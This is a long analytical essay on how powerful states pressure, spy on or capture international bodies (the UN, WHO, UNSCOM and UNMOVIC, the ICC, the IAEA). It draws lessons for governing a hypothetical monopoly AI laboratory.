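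On 30 June 2026 the General Assembly changed the rule for a four-year trial. The UN will return unspent money only when it has the cash, as Global Issues' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026) reported. In the example, that would keep the UN at $78 every year. The change is a simple and useful defence against a non-paying member, but members took 75 years and a near-bankruptcy to adopt it. It does not make anyone pay, and the UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, compared it to getting a boat to the coast for repair.

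In April the United States circulated diplomatic notes setting out nine "quick-hit" reforms as conditions for releasing more money, according to Reuters' *US conditions for paying U.N. dues include China curbs* (2026), which relayed a report by Devex. The reforms included changes to the pension system, fewer senior posts, less business-class travel and a 10% reduction in long-standing peacekeeping missions that the United States considered ineffective. Another would stop China from putting tens of millions of dollars a year into a discretionary fund in the Secretary-General's office. The UN's spokesman replied that dues were a treaty obligation. In the General Assembly's budget committee, China's delegate said that payments must not come "with strings attached", and the European Union also called for payment without conditions, according to the United Nations' *Amid Record High Arrears, UN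 Struggling to Survive as Organization* (2026).

The condition about China shows that it can be awkward to judge these demands by who makes them. A fund in the Secretary-General's office that depends on one government's gifts could plausibly give that government informal influence, and closing it might benefit every member, whatever the American motive.

The September payment consisted of $725 million for the regular budget and $102 million for peacekeeping. Washington did not immediately answer when Reuters asked about its reasons in August, so it is unclear whether the United States paid because the UN had met any of the nine conditions or because it wanted to keep its vote. The payment hardly reduced the total debt, because new bills kept arriving. On 30 September the United States still owed $1.31 billion for the regular budget and $2.95 billion for peacekeeping, according to the Congressional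 Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026). These were still the latest figures at the start of December. The total of $4.26 billion was almost exactly what the United States owed in April.

Schaefer credits US pressure with the largest ever cut to the UN's regular budget ($270 million for 2026), the loss of more than 2,900 posts, and a 15% reduction in peacekeeping spending. The United States wanted these cuts, but an organization that has run out of cash will cut spending whether or not it agrees with its debtor, and it may not cut the right things. Navarro accepts that the UN has duplicated work and too much bureaucracy, but argues that hiring freezes and emergency loans are signs of insolvency, not reform. More than 40 countries complained that the budget cuts fell too heavily on human rights work.

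Some US demands have not been met. Congress required the State Department to seek written agreements letting US auditors see the financial data of each organization that receives US funds. By June 2026 no UN body had signed one, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### The American departure from the WHO

Members' dues have supplied less than a fifth of the WHO's revenue in recent two-year budgets. Most of the rest is earmarked for a particular disease, region or project. Members agree on priorities, but donors decide which ones get money. Polio work has been well funded for decades, unlike work on heart disease and diabetes, which kill far more people. No rule forbids this, and members have tolerated it because the alternative was to pay higher dues.

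The United States was the WHO's largest donor for many years, and most of its money was voluntary. The WHO's constitution has no provision for leaving, but when the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave after a year's notice, on condition that the country paid its dues for the current financial year. President Trump gave notice in 2020, and President Biden cancelled it. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the United States left on 22 January 2026 without paying its dues for 2024 and 2025, about $260 million. American officials denied that they had to pay before leaving, and the WHO has no practical way to collect the money.

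The WHO reduced its budget for 2026–27 to $4.2 billion, about a fifth less than it had planned. In late 2025 it expected to lose about 2,400 of its 9,400 posts by the middle of 2026, through dismissals, retirements and unfilled vacancies. The American departure explains much of this, but other governments were also cutting aid.

### The charge that China has too much influence

In his order of January 2025, Trump said that the WHO had mishandled the COVID-19 pandemic, had failed to reform, and could not show independence from "the inappropriate political influence of WHO member states". American officials had China in mind. Trump also complained that China paid far less than the United States. That was true mainly of voluntary contributions. By Schaefer's count, China paid $2.2 billion in dues across the whole UN system in 2024 and gave only $265 million beyond them.

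So any undue influence China had at the WHO did not come from large donations. Most of the evidence about its influence concerns the first weeks of the pandemic. On 14 January 2020 the WHO passed on a preliminary Chinese finding that there was no clear evidence of the virus spreading between people. Later that month its director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, praised China's openness. In June 2020 the Associated Press published recordings of internal meetings from the same period, in which WHO officials complained that China was holding back data. They had praised China in public partly to get more information from it.

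In 2021, a panel led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, concluded that the WHO could have declared an international emergency over COVID-19 on 22 January 2020, about a week before it did.

The investigation into the origin of the virus is more troubling. The WHO negotiated its terms with China. The team that went to Wuhan in 2021 worked with an equal number of Chinese scientists and had limited access to raw data. Their joint report called a laboratory leak "extremely unlikely". Critics also note that Taiwan has not been invited to observe the WHO's annual assembly since 2016, although that is largely the member states' choice.

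The WHO rejects the charge. It says it treats all members impartially and that it declared its highest level of alarm on 30 January 2020, when there were fewer than 100 known cases and no deaths outside China. Tedros publicly disagreed with the joint report on the day it came out, saying the laboratory hypothesis needed more investigation and the team had trouble getting data. In 2025 a group of WHO advisers found that the available evidence favoured spread from animals, but said they could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not supplied the information they requested.

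An organization under Beijing's control would hardly have published that. I think the evidence fits dependence on China for information better than capture, because the WHO cannot send investigators into a country without permission, and its staff were afraid of losing what little access they had. Still, other governments relied on the WHO's public statements and did not know that its staff privately doubted China's candour. If the praise delayed anyone's precautions, China's control over access did harm without any Chinese official having to give an order.

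### When threats change behaviour

The threats that succeeded made demands the organization could meet. Helms–Biden set out what the UN had to do and what it would get in return, and the US then paid. The ILO could introduce a secret ballot. The WHO could not change what it had done in January 2020, and it had no power to make China hand over data. In 2011, American law meant that UNESCO could keep its US funding only by keeping Palestine out, and most members cared more about Palestine than about the money.

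Even people who favour pressure have doubts about how the United States has applied it recently. Schaefer complains that a review of American membership in international organizations, due within 180 days, took more than a year. The United States gave no reasons for most of the withdrawals that followed, which made them look arbitrary and gave the organizations nothing to fix. He wants the United States to publish its conditions and reward compliance, and he approves of some payments it made after the Security Council supported a force to fight gangs in Haiti. The State Department's own inspectors found that the office responsible had struggled to measure whether its reform efforts were working.

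Threats may affect other governments more than they affect budgets. Schaefer quotes Richard Gowan, a UN analyst, who reported that Security Council members avoid challenging the United States partly because they fear it will leave the UN. This fear can influence decisions that have nothing to do with dues, and it does not show up in voting or payment records. It would be even stronger at a monopoly laboratory if the departing state could take computers and scientists with it.

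When a state actually leaves, this tends to help the states that stay. China now pays more in dues than any other WHO member, and in May 2025 it promised $500 million over five years. That same month, the members agreed to raise everyone's dues by 20%. If they keep raising dues, the WHO will depend less on any one donor's gifts, including China's.

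## American intelligence inside the UN weapons inspections in Iraq

Unlike the WHO's investigators in China, the UN's weapons inspectors in Iraq had the right to make surprise visits, even to sites that Iraq had never declared. But they had few ways of finding out which sites to visit, so they relied on governments, above all the United States, for that information. American intelligence agencies used this arrangement for their own purposes.

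In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range over 150 kilometres. It created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to oversee this and put the IAEA in charge of the nuclear side. Iraq could not freely export oil until it complied. UNSCOM's first chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, recalled in *Yale-UN Oral History* (2000) that he had expected a quick technical job, since each day of delay cost Iraq about $30 million in oil sales. But within weeks his inspectors found freshly burned documents at a chemical weapons plant, and armed Iraqis shot at a team chasing trucks from a nuclear site.

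The Council had tried to make UNSCOM independent. UNSCOM reported directly to the Council and was funded by donations and frozen Iraqi assets, so the General Assembly could not use the budget to control whom it hired. This protected UNSCOM from most UN members, but not from the few that lent it experts and equipment.

### How UNSCOM came to depend on the United States

Scott Ritter, a former intelligence officer in the US Marines, joined UNSCOM in September 1991 to set up a small information unit in New York. Its job was to receive and sort what governments sent, mainly American aerial photographs. Ritter (1998) explained in *Yale-UN Oral History* that nobody meant the unit to collect intelligence itself.

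In the early months governments nominated most of the inspectors, and the United States sometimes proposed a target together with the size and training of the team. Ritter says that he and his colleagues ended this in 1992, and that UNSCOM then chose its own targets and teams. But when they looked for the best person in the world for a particular task, it was usually an American or a Briton. Americans and Britons got the important posts, and other nationalities filled many of the remaining ones.

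Ritter's job shows how hard it was for UNSCOM to avoid using staff on loan from governments. The UN paid him until early 1994. When he returned in July 1995 to lead the search for hidden weapons, new UN staffing rules prevented UNSCOM from hiring him, so the Pentagon paid him, and UNSCOM had to ask the American government every six months to extend his assignment.

Every inspector signed a contract to report only to the chairman. Ekeus thought most of them kept to it. Ritter said that every inspector supplied by a government went home and briefed that government. He also said that Russia sent some inspectors purely to collect information, which Russian diplomats in Baghdad passed to Iraqi leaders. Ritter is probably closer to the truth, because a government scientist on a short loan still had a career at home. Ekeus worried enough about leaks to Iraq that he told only a few people where a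 team would go next.

His secrecy made it harder for Iraq to prepare but also made UNSCOM hard to supervise. The commission's 21 members met twice a year and, according to Ritter, had no real say in operations. By the end, UNSCOM was so secretive that it could not tell the Security Council exactly what it was looking for.

### Intelligence that the UN had asked for

Much of what American agencies did around UNSCOM was help that the UN had requested, though news reports in early 1999 often treated all of it as one spying scandal. From August 1991 an American U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, flew over Iraq for UNSCOM. UNSCOM picked the targets, and the United States supplied the pilot and paid the whole cost. The film went to Washington, where American analysts studied it and sent prints and reports to New York.

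The United States also showed inspectors satellite pictures, some of them at Gateway, a centre in Bahrain that it ran with Britain, Canada and Australia. Gateway staff helped debrief returning teams, and the information went to the four governments. At first only Americans could see the pictures. Ritter says that UNSCOM threatened to close Gateway, and that the United States then let UNSCOM decide who needed to see the pictures, including Russians and French.

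UNSCOM also became less dependent on American analysis of the U-2 photographs. It brought in photo interpreters from other countries and asked for the rolls of film. In 1995 it began taking the film to Israel, whose analysts had more experience finding weapons that were moved on trucks.

The evidence for this is good because the people involved described it openly. Iraq also knew about it, because its embassy in Bahrain stood across a lagoon from Gateway. The four governments learned things about Iraq that they would otherwise have missed, but UNSCOM got what it needed and chose where the plane flew. This was not capture, because the Security Council had called on members to help.

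### The joint interception of Iraqi radio

In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had run weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. According to Time, he told the CIA that the units hiding Iraq's weapons were the same ones that guarded Saddam. Anyone who eavesdropped on those units to find missiles would also learn about the security of Saddam, whom the United States wanted to remove.

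Ritter persuaded Israel to lend UNSCOM commercial radio scanners, and Ekeus approved their use in 1996. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reports that inspectors carried the scanners around Iraq and sent the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for decoding and translation. The results came back too late to catch a truck on the move, but they helped UNSCOM understand how Iraq hid things.

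Disputes over sharing the data began almost at once. In a September 1996 memo quoted in Gellman's *UNSCOM colluded with US*, Ekeus complained to the director of the CIA that UNSCOM had been "denied access to the data" after three of these missions. Ekeus also said that he warned members of the Security Council in early 1997 that the search for weapons might produce information useful for tracking Saddam. They therefore had some notice of the risk, but that does not mean they consented to it.

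Richard Butler, an Australian diplomat, succeeded Ekeus in July 1997. In March 1998 the United States replaced the portable scanners with automatic equipment that sent signals by satellite to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American eavesdropping agency. *Time* reported that Pentagon intelligence agents entered Baghdad as UNSCOM staff to install it. Washington allowed only Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, to see the results. The NSA supplied partial transcripts, whereas Israel had supplied full ones.

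The people involved disagree about what happened:

- Ritter told Lynch (1999), in *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say*, that the United Nations had run the earlier operation, but that in 1998 the Americans "bullied their way in and took it over". He said UNSCOM had not received a single briefing from the new system when he resigned that August.
- American officials said that the change protected inspectors, whom the Iraqis might have caught with hidden scanners. They said that they had passed on everything relevant and cut off only Ritter, whom they regarded as a liability.
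- Butler called it "completely false" that he had handed an UNSCOM function to the Americans, and said he had accepted help only for disarmament.
- Ekeus said that in his time the listening was multinational and that the lead country was not the United States.

According to UN accounts that Gellman reported, Butler told aides to Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, that he knew nothing of eavesdropping under cover of inspections. Two days after that report, officials confirmed that Butler had access to intercepts. He may have meant only that he knew of no eavesdropping for America's own purposes.

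Until 7 January 1999, American officials denied using intelligence gathered with UNSCOM for American purposes. They then confirmed that Washington had kept material that might help it destabilize Saddam, and one asked *Time* whether they were supposed to "put our fingers in our ears". They said the material had proved to be of little value.

With that confirmation, the evidence is strong that the United States used UNSCOM's presence to collect intelligence and kept some of it. The evidence is much weaker on why it took over and how much it withheld, because Ritter was angry with Washington and American officials had an obvious interest in playing the matter down. When UNSCOM staff suspected that the NSA was holding things back, American officials arranged a visit to the agency's headquarters to see the raw material, but the visitors had no independent copy to compare it with and so could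 not tell whether anything was missing.

The 1998 operation meets the definition of capture even if Butler got something useful from it. UNSCOM provided cover for a system that one member controlled. The other members had agreed to disarm Iraq, not to help the United States watch Saddam's guards.

### Antennas hidden in the camera system

UNSCOM had more than a hundred remote-controlled cameras at factories that could have made weapons, according to *UNSCOM* by Jacobs (1999), a former chief inspector. In 1996 American technicians installed equipment to relay the pictures to UNSCOM's Baghdad headquarters. *The Washington Post* reported on 2 March 1999 that they had also hidden antennas in the equipment to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops, according to Springer's summary in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*.

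Unlike the radio interception, this was an American secret from UNSCOM, and its targets had nothing to do with hidden weapons. Annan, Butler and Ekeus all denied knowing about it. The *Post* said that UNSCOM had neither authorized the operation nor benefited from it, and that at least two other technicians on loan for the camera system worked for the CIA, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*

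The evidence here comes mostly from one newspaper's investigation, based on documents and unnamed officials. A White House spokesman said everything the United States did was meant to support UNSCOM, but would not comment on whether information had been kept from UNSCOM. In *Goodbye UNSCOM*, Malone considered the spying allegations irrefutable by then because so many damaging leaks had accumulated. The newspaper's report is probably true, but there is less public evidence for it than for the joint interception.

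Ekeus said in 2000 that he did not know whether an undercover operation had taken place, but that one would have been "stupid beyond belief". Two years later he accused the United States and other countries of manipulating the inspections and seeking information on Saddam's whereabouts, BBC News reported. His accusation supports the general charge that the inspections were misused, but it does not confirm the claim about the antennas.

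If the *Post* was right, UNSCOM never chose to help the United States, so a contract forbidding inspectors to spy would not have stopped the spying. UNSCOM would have needed its own technicians who could take the equipment apart and recognize what did not belong.

### Bombing and the end of UNSCOM

Iraq had stopped cooperating before the revelations, so they were not the cause. In January 1998 it obstructed inspection teams, saying they included too many Americans and Britons. It banned inspections in August and monitoring in October. UNSCOM left in mid-December, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. Malone suggests that Iraq may have seen little point in complying, because the United States wanted Saddam gone in any case.

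The bombing made the spying look worse. Of the 100 targets on the American list, 49 were palaces, security offices and other sites belonging to the Iraqi regime itself, and only 13 were connected to chemical or biological weapons or missiles. The defence analyst William Arkin (1999) wrote in *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose* that the files pilots used to bomb buildings were based on those UNSCOM had prepared for inspecting them. He had spoken to almost a dozen officers and analysts but named few of them. American officials told *Time* that the intercepts had helped only moderately. Both accounts may be right, because inspectors had learned a great deal about these buildings without intercepting anything.

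After January 1999 the United States could not persuade the Security Council to send UNSCOM back. Russia wanted to abolish UNSCOM, and in February Butler said he would not seek another term. In March a 20-person review panel, with 14 members from UNSCOM and the IAEA, recommended inspections that were "if anything, more intrusive". The panel also advised UNSCOM to use UN employees wherever possible instead of experts on loan from governments, and to use inspections only to carry out Council resolutions.

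Iraq had no UN weapons inspections for almost four years, which hurt the United States too. The CIA reported that Iraq's weapons programmes were difficult to assess without access on the ground, according to Nextgov's *Iraq foils high-tech weapons inspections* (2000).

### What UNMOVIC changed

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). The United States wanted Ekeus to lead it, but the Council did not approve him and settled on Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, according to Arms Control Today's *Shifting Priorities*. The resolution creating UNMOVIC required staff from as many countries as possible and made them international civil servants under Article 100 of the UN Charter. UNMOVIC therefore gave inspectors UN contracts and paid them itself.

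International Information Programs, a US government news service, reported that Blix promised "clear and rigid" rules for intelligence. Governments could offer tips, which UNMOVIC would check before using, but they would get no intelligence in return. UNMOVIC still needed aircraft from governments, but in early 2003 it had more than one supplier, using French Mirage jets as well as the American U-2.

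UNMOVIC's inspectors returned in November 2002 and carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites before they left in March 2003. They supervised the destruction of about 70 missiles that exceeded the permitted range. Blix later said that tips from governments had led to finds at only three sites, and that none of the finds was a weapon of mass destruction. The United States badly wanted proof of such weapons, but UNMOVIC did not supply it, and an American-led search after the invasion found no stockpiles either.

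UNMOVIC, then, did well at judging intelligence for itself. It is less clear whether its staffing rules kept spies out. No comparable scandal has emerged, but its inspectors worked in Iraq for less than four months, and the antennas in UNSCOM's equipment reportedly stayed secret for about three years. American and British agencies are also said to have eavesdropped on UN officials during this period, but those claims concern UN offices, which staffing rules for inspectors could not protect. The new contracts did little to secure Iraq's cooperation, which owed more to the American troops gathering nearby. The United States invaded Iraq even though UNMOVIC had not given it the answer it wanted.

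### Why a single supplier matters

UNSCOM had the most control when it had an alternative to American help. It could take U-2 film to Israel if American analysis was poor, and it could threaten to do without Gateway. After March 1998 it had no other source of intercepts, so it had to accept the NSA's extracts and its word that nothing relevant was missing. An organization that cannot produce something vital itself, find another supplier or check what it receives has little protection against a supplier that wants more than it openly asks for.

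A monopoly laboratory might depend on one country for advanced chips, security specialists, or intelligence about illegal AI development elsewhere. The country that supplied the intelligence could direct the laboratory's attention to a rival and overlook its own companies. The engineers who installed and maintained the computers would have access to model weights, much as the technicians who fitted UNSCOM's camera relays had access to Iraqi radio traffic.

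## Spying and host-state power at international headquarters

UNSCOM was exposed to American intelligence because it worked in the field with borrowed equipment. A treaty protects an organization's headquarters, which should make it safer than a field operation, but the building is still in a host country, and its phone lines, bank accounts and software come from companies based in particular countries.

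### What a headquarters agreement covers

A headquarters agreement is a treaty between an organization and its host state. The United Nations and the United States signed one in 1947. Under it, American police may not enter the headquarters district in New York without the Secretary-General's consent. The United States must let delegates, UN staff and invited guests travel to the district, regardless of its relations with their governments, and must give them visas promptly and free of charge. It must also use its powers to ensure that the district gets electricity, water, telephone service and snow removal on fair terms. A 1946 UN convention adds immunity from legal process, so national courts cannot hear a case against the UN or seize its property without the UN's consent.

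Outside the headquarters, the host state still controls visas, police, electricity and networks. If it breaks its commitments, the organization has guards and lawyers but cannot force it to comply.

The two sides have also never agreed on what the United States promised. When Congress approved the agreement, it reserved the right to protect national security and to control entry to the rest of the country. American governments read this as permission to refuse visitors they consider dangerous. United Nations lawyers rejected that reading in 1953, arguing that if the United States could deny access on security grounds, it could revoke any other UN right on the same grounds. In the section of the U.S. Code on UN employees, Congress has since acknowledged a duty to "permit and to facilitate" travel by people on UN business. Some delegates get visas that only let them travel within 25 miles of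 Columbus Circle in Manhattan.

### Surveillance in New York and Addis Ababa

Inviolable premises offer little protection against eavesdropping, because a spy can tap a cable or break a cipher without entering the building. Three cases have become public in some detail, and the evidence for them varies a good deal.

In January 2003 the United States and Britain wanted the Security Council to back an invasion of Iraq. Frank Koza, an official at the NSA, asked British colleagues by email for help with a "surge" of eavesdropping on Council delegations, especially those of undecided members such as Angola, Chile and Pakistan. *The Observer*, a British newspaper, published the email that March. Some American commentators called it a forgery because it had British spellings, but a newspaper employee had introduced them. Katharine Gun, a translator at GCHQ, the British eavesdropping agency, then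 admitted that she had leaked the email. Prosecutors charged her under the Official Secrets Act and dropped the case in February 2004.

Gun's confession makes it close to certain that the NSA made the request. How much the agencies collected is unknown, but the spying did not win the vote. The United States and Britain gave up on the resolution because they could not find nine supporters.

The second case rests on documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, took from the agency. In August 2013 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported that the NSA had cracked the encryption of the UN's internal video conferences in the summer of 2012. In about three weeks the number of decrypted communications rose from 12 to 458. The evidence is strong because NSA staff wrote the documents for one another and the American government did not dispute that they were real, though an agency may exaggerate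 its successes to its own managers. That October a UN spokesman said the United States had promised that it was not monitoring UN communications and would not do so in future, but he would not say whether it had in the past.

According to the same documents, the NSA had also caught Chinese intelligence spying on the UN. The host state has the easiest access to an organization's cables, but other states can spy on it too.

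The third case also involves a state other than the host. China paid for the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia, and a Chinese state company built it. In January 2018 the French newspaper *Le Monde* reported that the building's servers had sent data to Shanghai every night between midnight and 2 a.m. from 2012 until technicians noticed in January 2017. It also reported that a search had found hidden microphones. China's ambassador to the African Union called the story absurd, and the head of the African Union's commission said he had seen no sign of spying.

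*Le Monde* relied on unnamed African Union staff, and no one has published the network records, so this evidence is weaker than a leaked document. The African Union denied the report, but it depended on Chinese money and had reason to avoid a quarrel, so its denial doesn't settle much. It had also reportedly bought new servers and turned down a Chinese offer to configure them. In December 2020 Reuters, citing an internal memo, reported that hackers had been copying footage from the building's security cameras. Researchers linked the hackers to China, which denied this too. I think some form of Chinese spying on the building is likely, but the public evidence cannot show whether the builders planned it from the start.

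None of this amounts to capture by itself. A government that reads other delegations' messages bargains better, but the organization still does what its members decide. The danger is that the government can then act on what it learns, such as which delegate to press or which official is about to report something awkward.

### Refusing entry

The United States achieved very little when it refused a visa in November 1988 to Yasser Arafat, the leader of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), who wanted to address the General Assembly in New York. Secretary of State George Shultz said that Arafat condoned terrorism. The Assembly voted 154 to 2, with only the United States and Israel against, to move its debate on Palestine to Geneva, where Arafat spoke on 13 December. The next day he renounced terrorism in words that Washington accepted, and the United States opened talks with the PLO.

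The second refusal, in August 2025, was broader. The United States denied or revoked visas for Mahmoud Abbas, the Palestinian president, and about 80 other Palestinian officials before the Assembly's annual meeting. It accused them of undermining peace, partly by taking their case to international courts. This time the Assembly stayed in New York and voted 145 to 5 to let Abbas speak by video. He therefore gave his speech but missed the private meetings that are the main reason leaders travel to the UN, in a week when France, Britain and several other countries recognized a Palestinian state.

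The UN also has a legal remedy that it has barely used. Either the UN or the United States can take a dispute over the headquarters agreement to a panel of three arbitrators. When Congress ordered the PLO's mission to the UN closed, the International Court of Justice ruled in April 1988 that the United States had to accept arbitration. The American government instead sued in federal court in New York, where a judge held that the new law did not override the headquarters agreement, and the mission stayed open. But no Secretary-General appears to have taken a visa refusal to arbitration. A ruling would come long after the meeting the visa was for, and the UN would still need the host's goodwill the following year. Complaints usually go to a 19-member committee on relations with the host country, which reports to the General Assembly and cannot order anyone to issue a visa.

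Moving a meeting is quicker than suing the host state, though it has drawbacks. The member states of the International Criminal Court (ICC) had planned to hold their 2026 assembly at UN headquarters, but in September they moved it to The Hague, where the court is based. According to the ICC's *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties* (2026), they did so because the United States had sanctioned some of the court's elected officials and visa restrictions affected some delegations and campaign groups. The meeting shrank from 11 days to 8 (Jimenez Martinez, *Governing Under Siege*, 2026).

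### Cutting off services

The ICC, which has 125 member states, tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. The United States is neither a member nor the host, so it has no vote at the court and no control over visas or the police. Even so, the United States has damaged the court more than any host has damaged the UN.

In November 2024 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. In February 2025 President Trump signed an order allowing sanctions on people who helped the court investigate the United States or its allies. The court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, was sanctioned first, followed by judges and deputy prosecutors. In August 2026 OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, added the court's president, Tomoko Akane of Japan. The blog Mr. Sanctions (2026) reports that the State Department had counted 17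 sanctioned persons by early October.

Such sanctions forbid Americans to provide a listed person with money, goods or services. Daily life quickly becomes difficult for that person, because most people's cards, email and online shopping run through American companies. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court as a whole, and who disconnected Khan is still disputed. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, lost her credit cards. Three judges are suing the American government to overturn the sanctions, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*.

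On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the court itself. American companies have six months to end their business with it, and the court loses the use of the dollar, as Quell (2026) reported in *‘Piece by piece’*. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the aim was "crippling its ability to operate against us".

OFAC issued four licences the same day that exempt certain dealings from the ban. One covers telecommunications and enterprise software, and another covers pensions. The software licence has no end date, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026), which was relaying a Dutch newspaper. However, the United States can withdraw a licence at any time, as the sanctions researcher James Patrick Sexton pointed out in the Asser Institute's *US sanctions against the ICC* (2026). The court could therefore still lose the dealings the licences allow, and a government that wants concessions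 may find that threat more useful than a complete ban.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that the United States had asked the court to drop its investigations of Israeli leaders and of American troops in Afghanistan, and to amend its founding treaty so that it could never prosecute Trump. If the court gave in, this would be much like capture, except by a state that never joined. There is no public sign that the court has given in, and Akane said it would carry on with "independence and impartiality". But outsiders would struggle to notice a smaller concession, such as a prosecutor quietly ceasing to pursue a case.

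### How the court has tried to protect itself

The court began preparing early. In 2025 it paid staff months in advance in case its bank cut it off, and it decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company that the German government owns. Sexton reports that, according to a court official, more than 90% of the court's work relied directly or indirectly on American companies at the start of 2025. He thinks a complete break from them is nearly impossible.

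Switching to European suppliers has not solved the problem, because they also fear the United States. The Dutch company ProcoliX, which supplied cloud services and secure email, had dropped its contracts with the court by 21 September, according to the Russian trade site CNews (2026). That was more than two weeks before the United States sanctioned the court itself. Lawyers call this overcompliance, meaning that a company obeys sanctions that do not bind it because losing one customer costs less than losing access to American banks. Campaign groups have the same fear. The *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026) from the CICC, a coalition that supports the court, warns that sanctions endanger groups' work giving the court evidence and representing victims.

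If activated, the European Union (EU)'s blocking statute would forbid European companies to comply with the American sanctions, and they could face fines if they did. Spain asked for its use in May 2026, and Reboul (2026) argues in *The Clock Is Ticking* that the European Commission should activate it before the wind-down period ends. Sexton doubts that it would work, since most companies would rather pay a European fine than lose access to the American financial system. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says the statute could shield the European business of the Dutch banks ING, Rabobank and ABN AMRO but not their operations in the United States. The EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, said on 9 November that the statute was a last resort, and the Commission set no date for activating it, according to EconoTimes' *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating* (2026).

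A public bank may be a better answer than a law that pushes private banks to take the risk, because the United States would find it much harder to threaten a central bank than a commercial lender. On 2 December, Amnesty International and the International Federation for Human Rights warned that the court could soon lose basic banking services and called on the EU to give it access to the European Central Bank (Amnesty International USA, *EU*, 2026).

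### Neutral sites, several sites and owned equipment

A neutral host has no reason to turn away a rival's delegates, and the General Assembly's move to Geneva in 1988 worked because Switzerland was willing to admit Arafat. Neutrality offers much less protection against spying. For decades the Swiss company Crypto AG sold cipher machines to governments that trusted it partly because it was Swiss. In 2020 *The Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned the company and rigged its machines. A host also needs a capable security service. In April 2018 Dutch officers caught four Russian military intelligence agents in The Hague with equipment for breaking into the wireless network of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Even a loyal host may be too weak to help. The Netherlands wants to protect the ICC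 but cannot make Dutch banks serve the court.

Using several sites prevents any one host from shutting everything down, and it can force a powerful state to negotiate. Swift, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, used to keep a copy of its European traffic at a data centre in Virginia. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain data from the centre, which the public learned only in 2006. Swift then reorganized its network and added a centre in Switzerland, so that European messages no longer had to pass through the United States. The United States then had to ask the EU for access, and in 2010 the two sides agreed that Europol, the EU's police agency, would check each request. But every additional site needs guards, staff and equipment, and every additional copy of secret data increases the risk of theft.

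If an organization owns its equipment, a supplier can't switch it off. This approach suits email and document storage, where good open-source software exists. The organization then has to pay for engineers who can maintain and defend the system, which is a heavy burden for a body the size of the ICC. It also can't own everything it depends on, since no court can issue its own currency or build its own aircraft.

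For a monopoly AI laboratory, the location of the data centres and the supply of chips would matter much more than the location of the offices. Diplomats can meet in Geneva at two weeks' notice, or by video, but a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city takes years to build and cannot be moved. The host state could cut the power, or send in soldiers to seize the machines and the model weights stored on them, and a treaty clause on inviolable premises would be the only obstacle. Chips give other states similar power. American companies design most of the advanced ones, a Taiwanese company makes most of them, and a Dutch company builds the machines needed to make them. A laboratory in Singapore would need all three countries to keep approving its orders for replacements and upgrades. Any of them could grant permission for now and keep the right to withdraw it, as the United States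 has done with the ICC.

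## The IAEA's double task of promoting and policing nuclear energy

The pressure on the ICC came from outside, but an organization can also go wrong because its founders gave it two jobs and success at one makes the other harder. The usual example is the IAEA, which helps countries use nuclear energy and also checks that they are not using it to make bombs.

### Two tasks in one statute

The IAEA's statute came into force in July 1957. Under Article II, the agency must try to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity". It must also ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its help for military purposes. Policing was the smaller task at first, because inspectors could check only projects that the agency had helped or that governments had asked it to check. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970 expanded this task by requiring members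 without nuclear weapons to open all their nuclear material to IAEA inspection, though it exempted the five recognized nuclear powers.

A board of 35 governors supervises the IAEA. Each year the outgoing board gives seats to the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology. If any of eight regions has no member among the ten, the most advanced member in that region also gets a seat. The annual conference of all members elects the other 22 governors by region. Members have amended these rules three times, most recently in 1989. Each governor has one vote, and nobody has a veto. A simple majority can find a state in breach of its inspection agreement, but setting the size of the budget requires two-thirds. The United States can therefore lose a vote, but countries with large nuclear industries always have seats.

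The IAEA pays for inspections from its regular budget, which members fund through assessed contributions on a scale modelled on the UN's. A state under suspicion therefore can't escape inspection by refusing to pay a fee. Practical help, such as equipment and training, depends mostly on voluntary contributions. Under the statute these go into a general fund that the board controls, but donors also give money for purposes they choose, including inspections. One reason they fund inspections is that large payers held the regular budget almost flat in real terms from the mid-1980s until 2003, while the number of sites to inspect grew.

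### The argument over combining them

An agency that promotes nuclear energy counts new reactors and completed projects as successes, and news of a safety problem or missing uranium threatens those successes. The IAEA's director general is responsible for both promoting nuclear energy and policing it, and answers to a board on which the countries with the most nuclear technology and materials to sell have guaranteed seats. Even honest staff therefore have a reason to interpret ambiguous evidence as harmless. Outsiders can't easily correct them, because inspection files are confidential and in most countries no second agency visits the same sites.

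The argument is stronger for safety than for weapons. A government that makes a bomb with civilian equipment damages the whole nuclear trade, so even an agency keen to promote nuclear energy has reason to catch it. An honest report on radiation and cancer does not protect the industry in this way.

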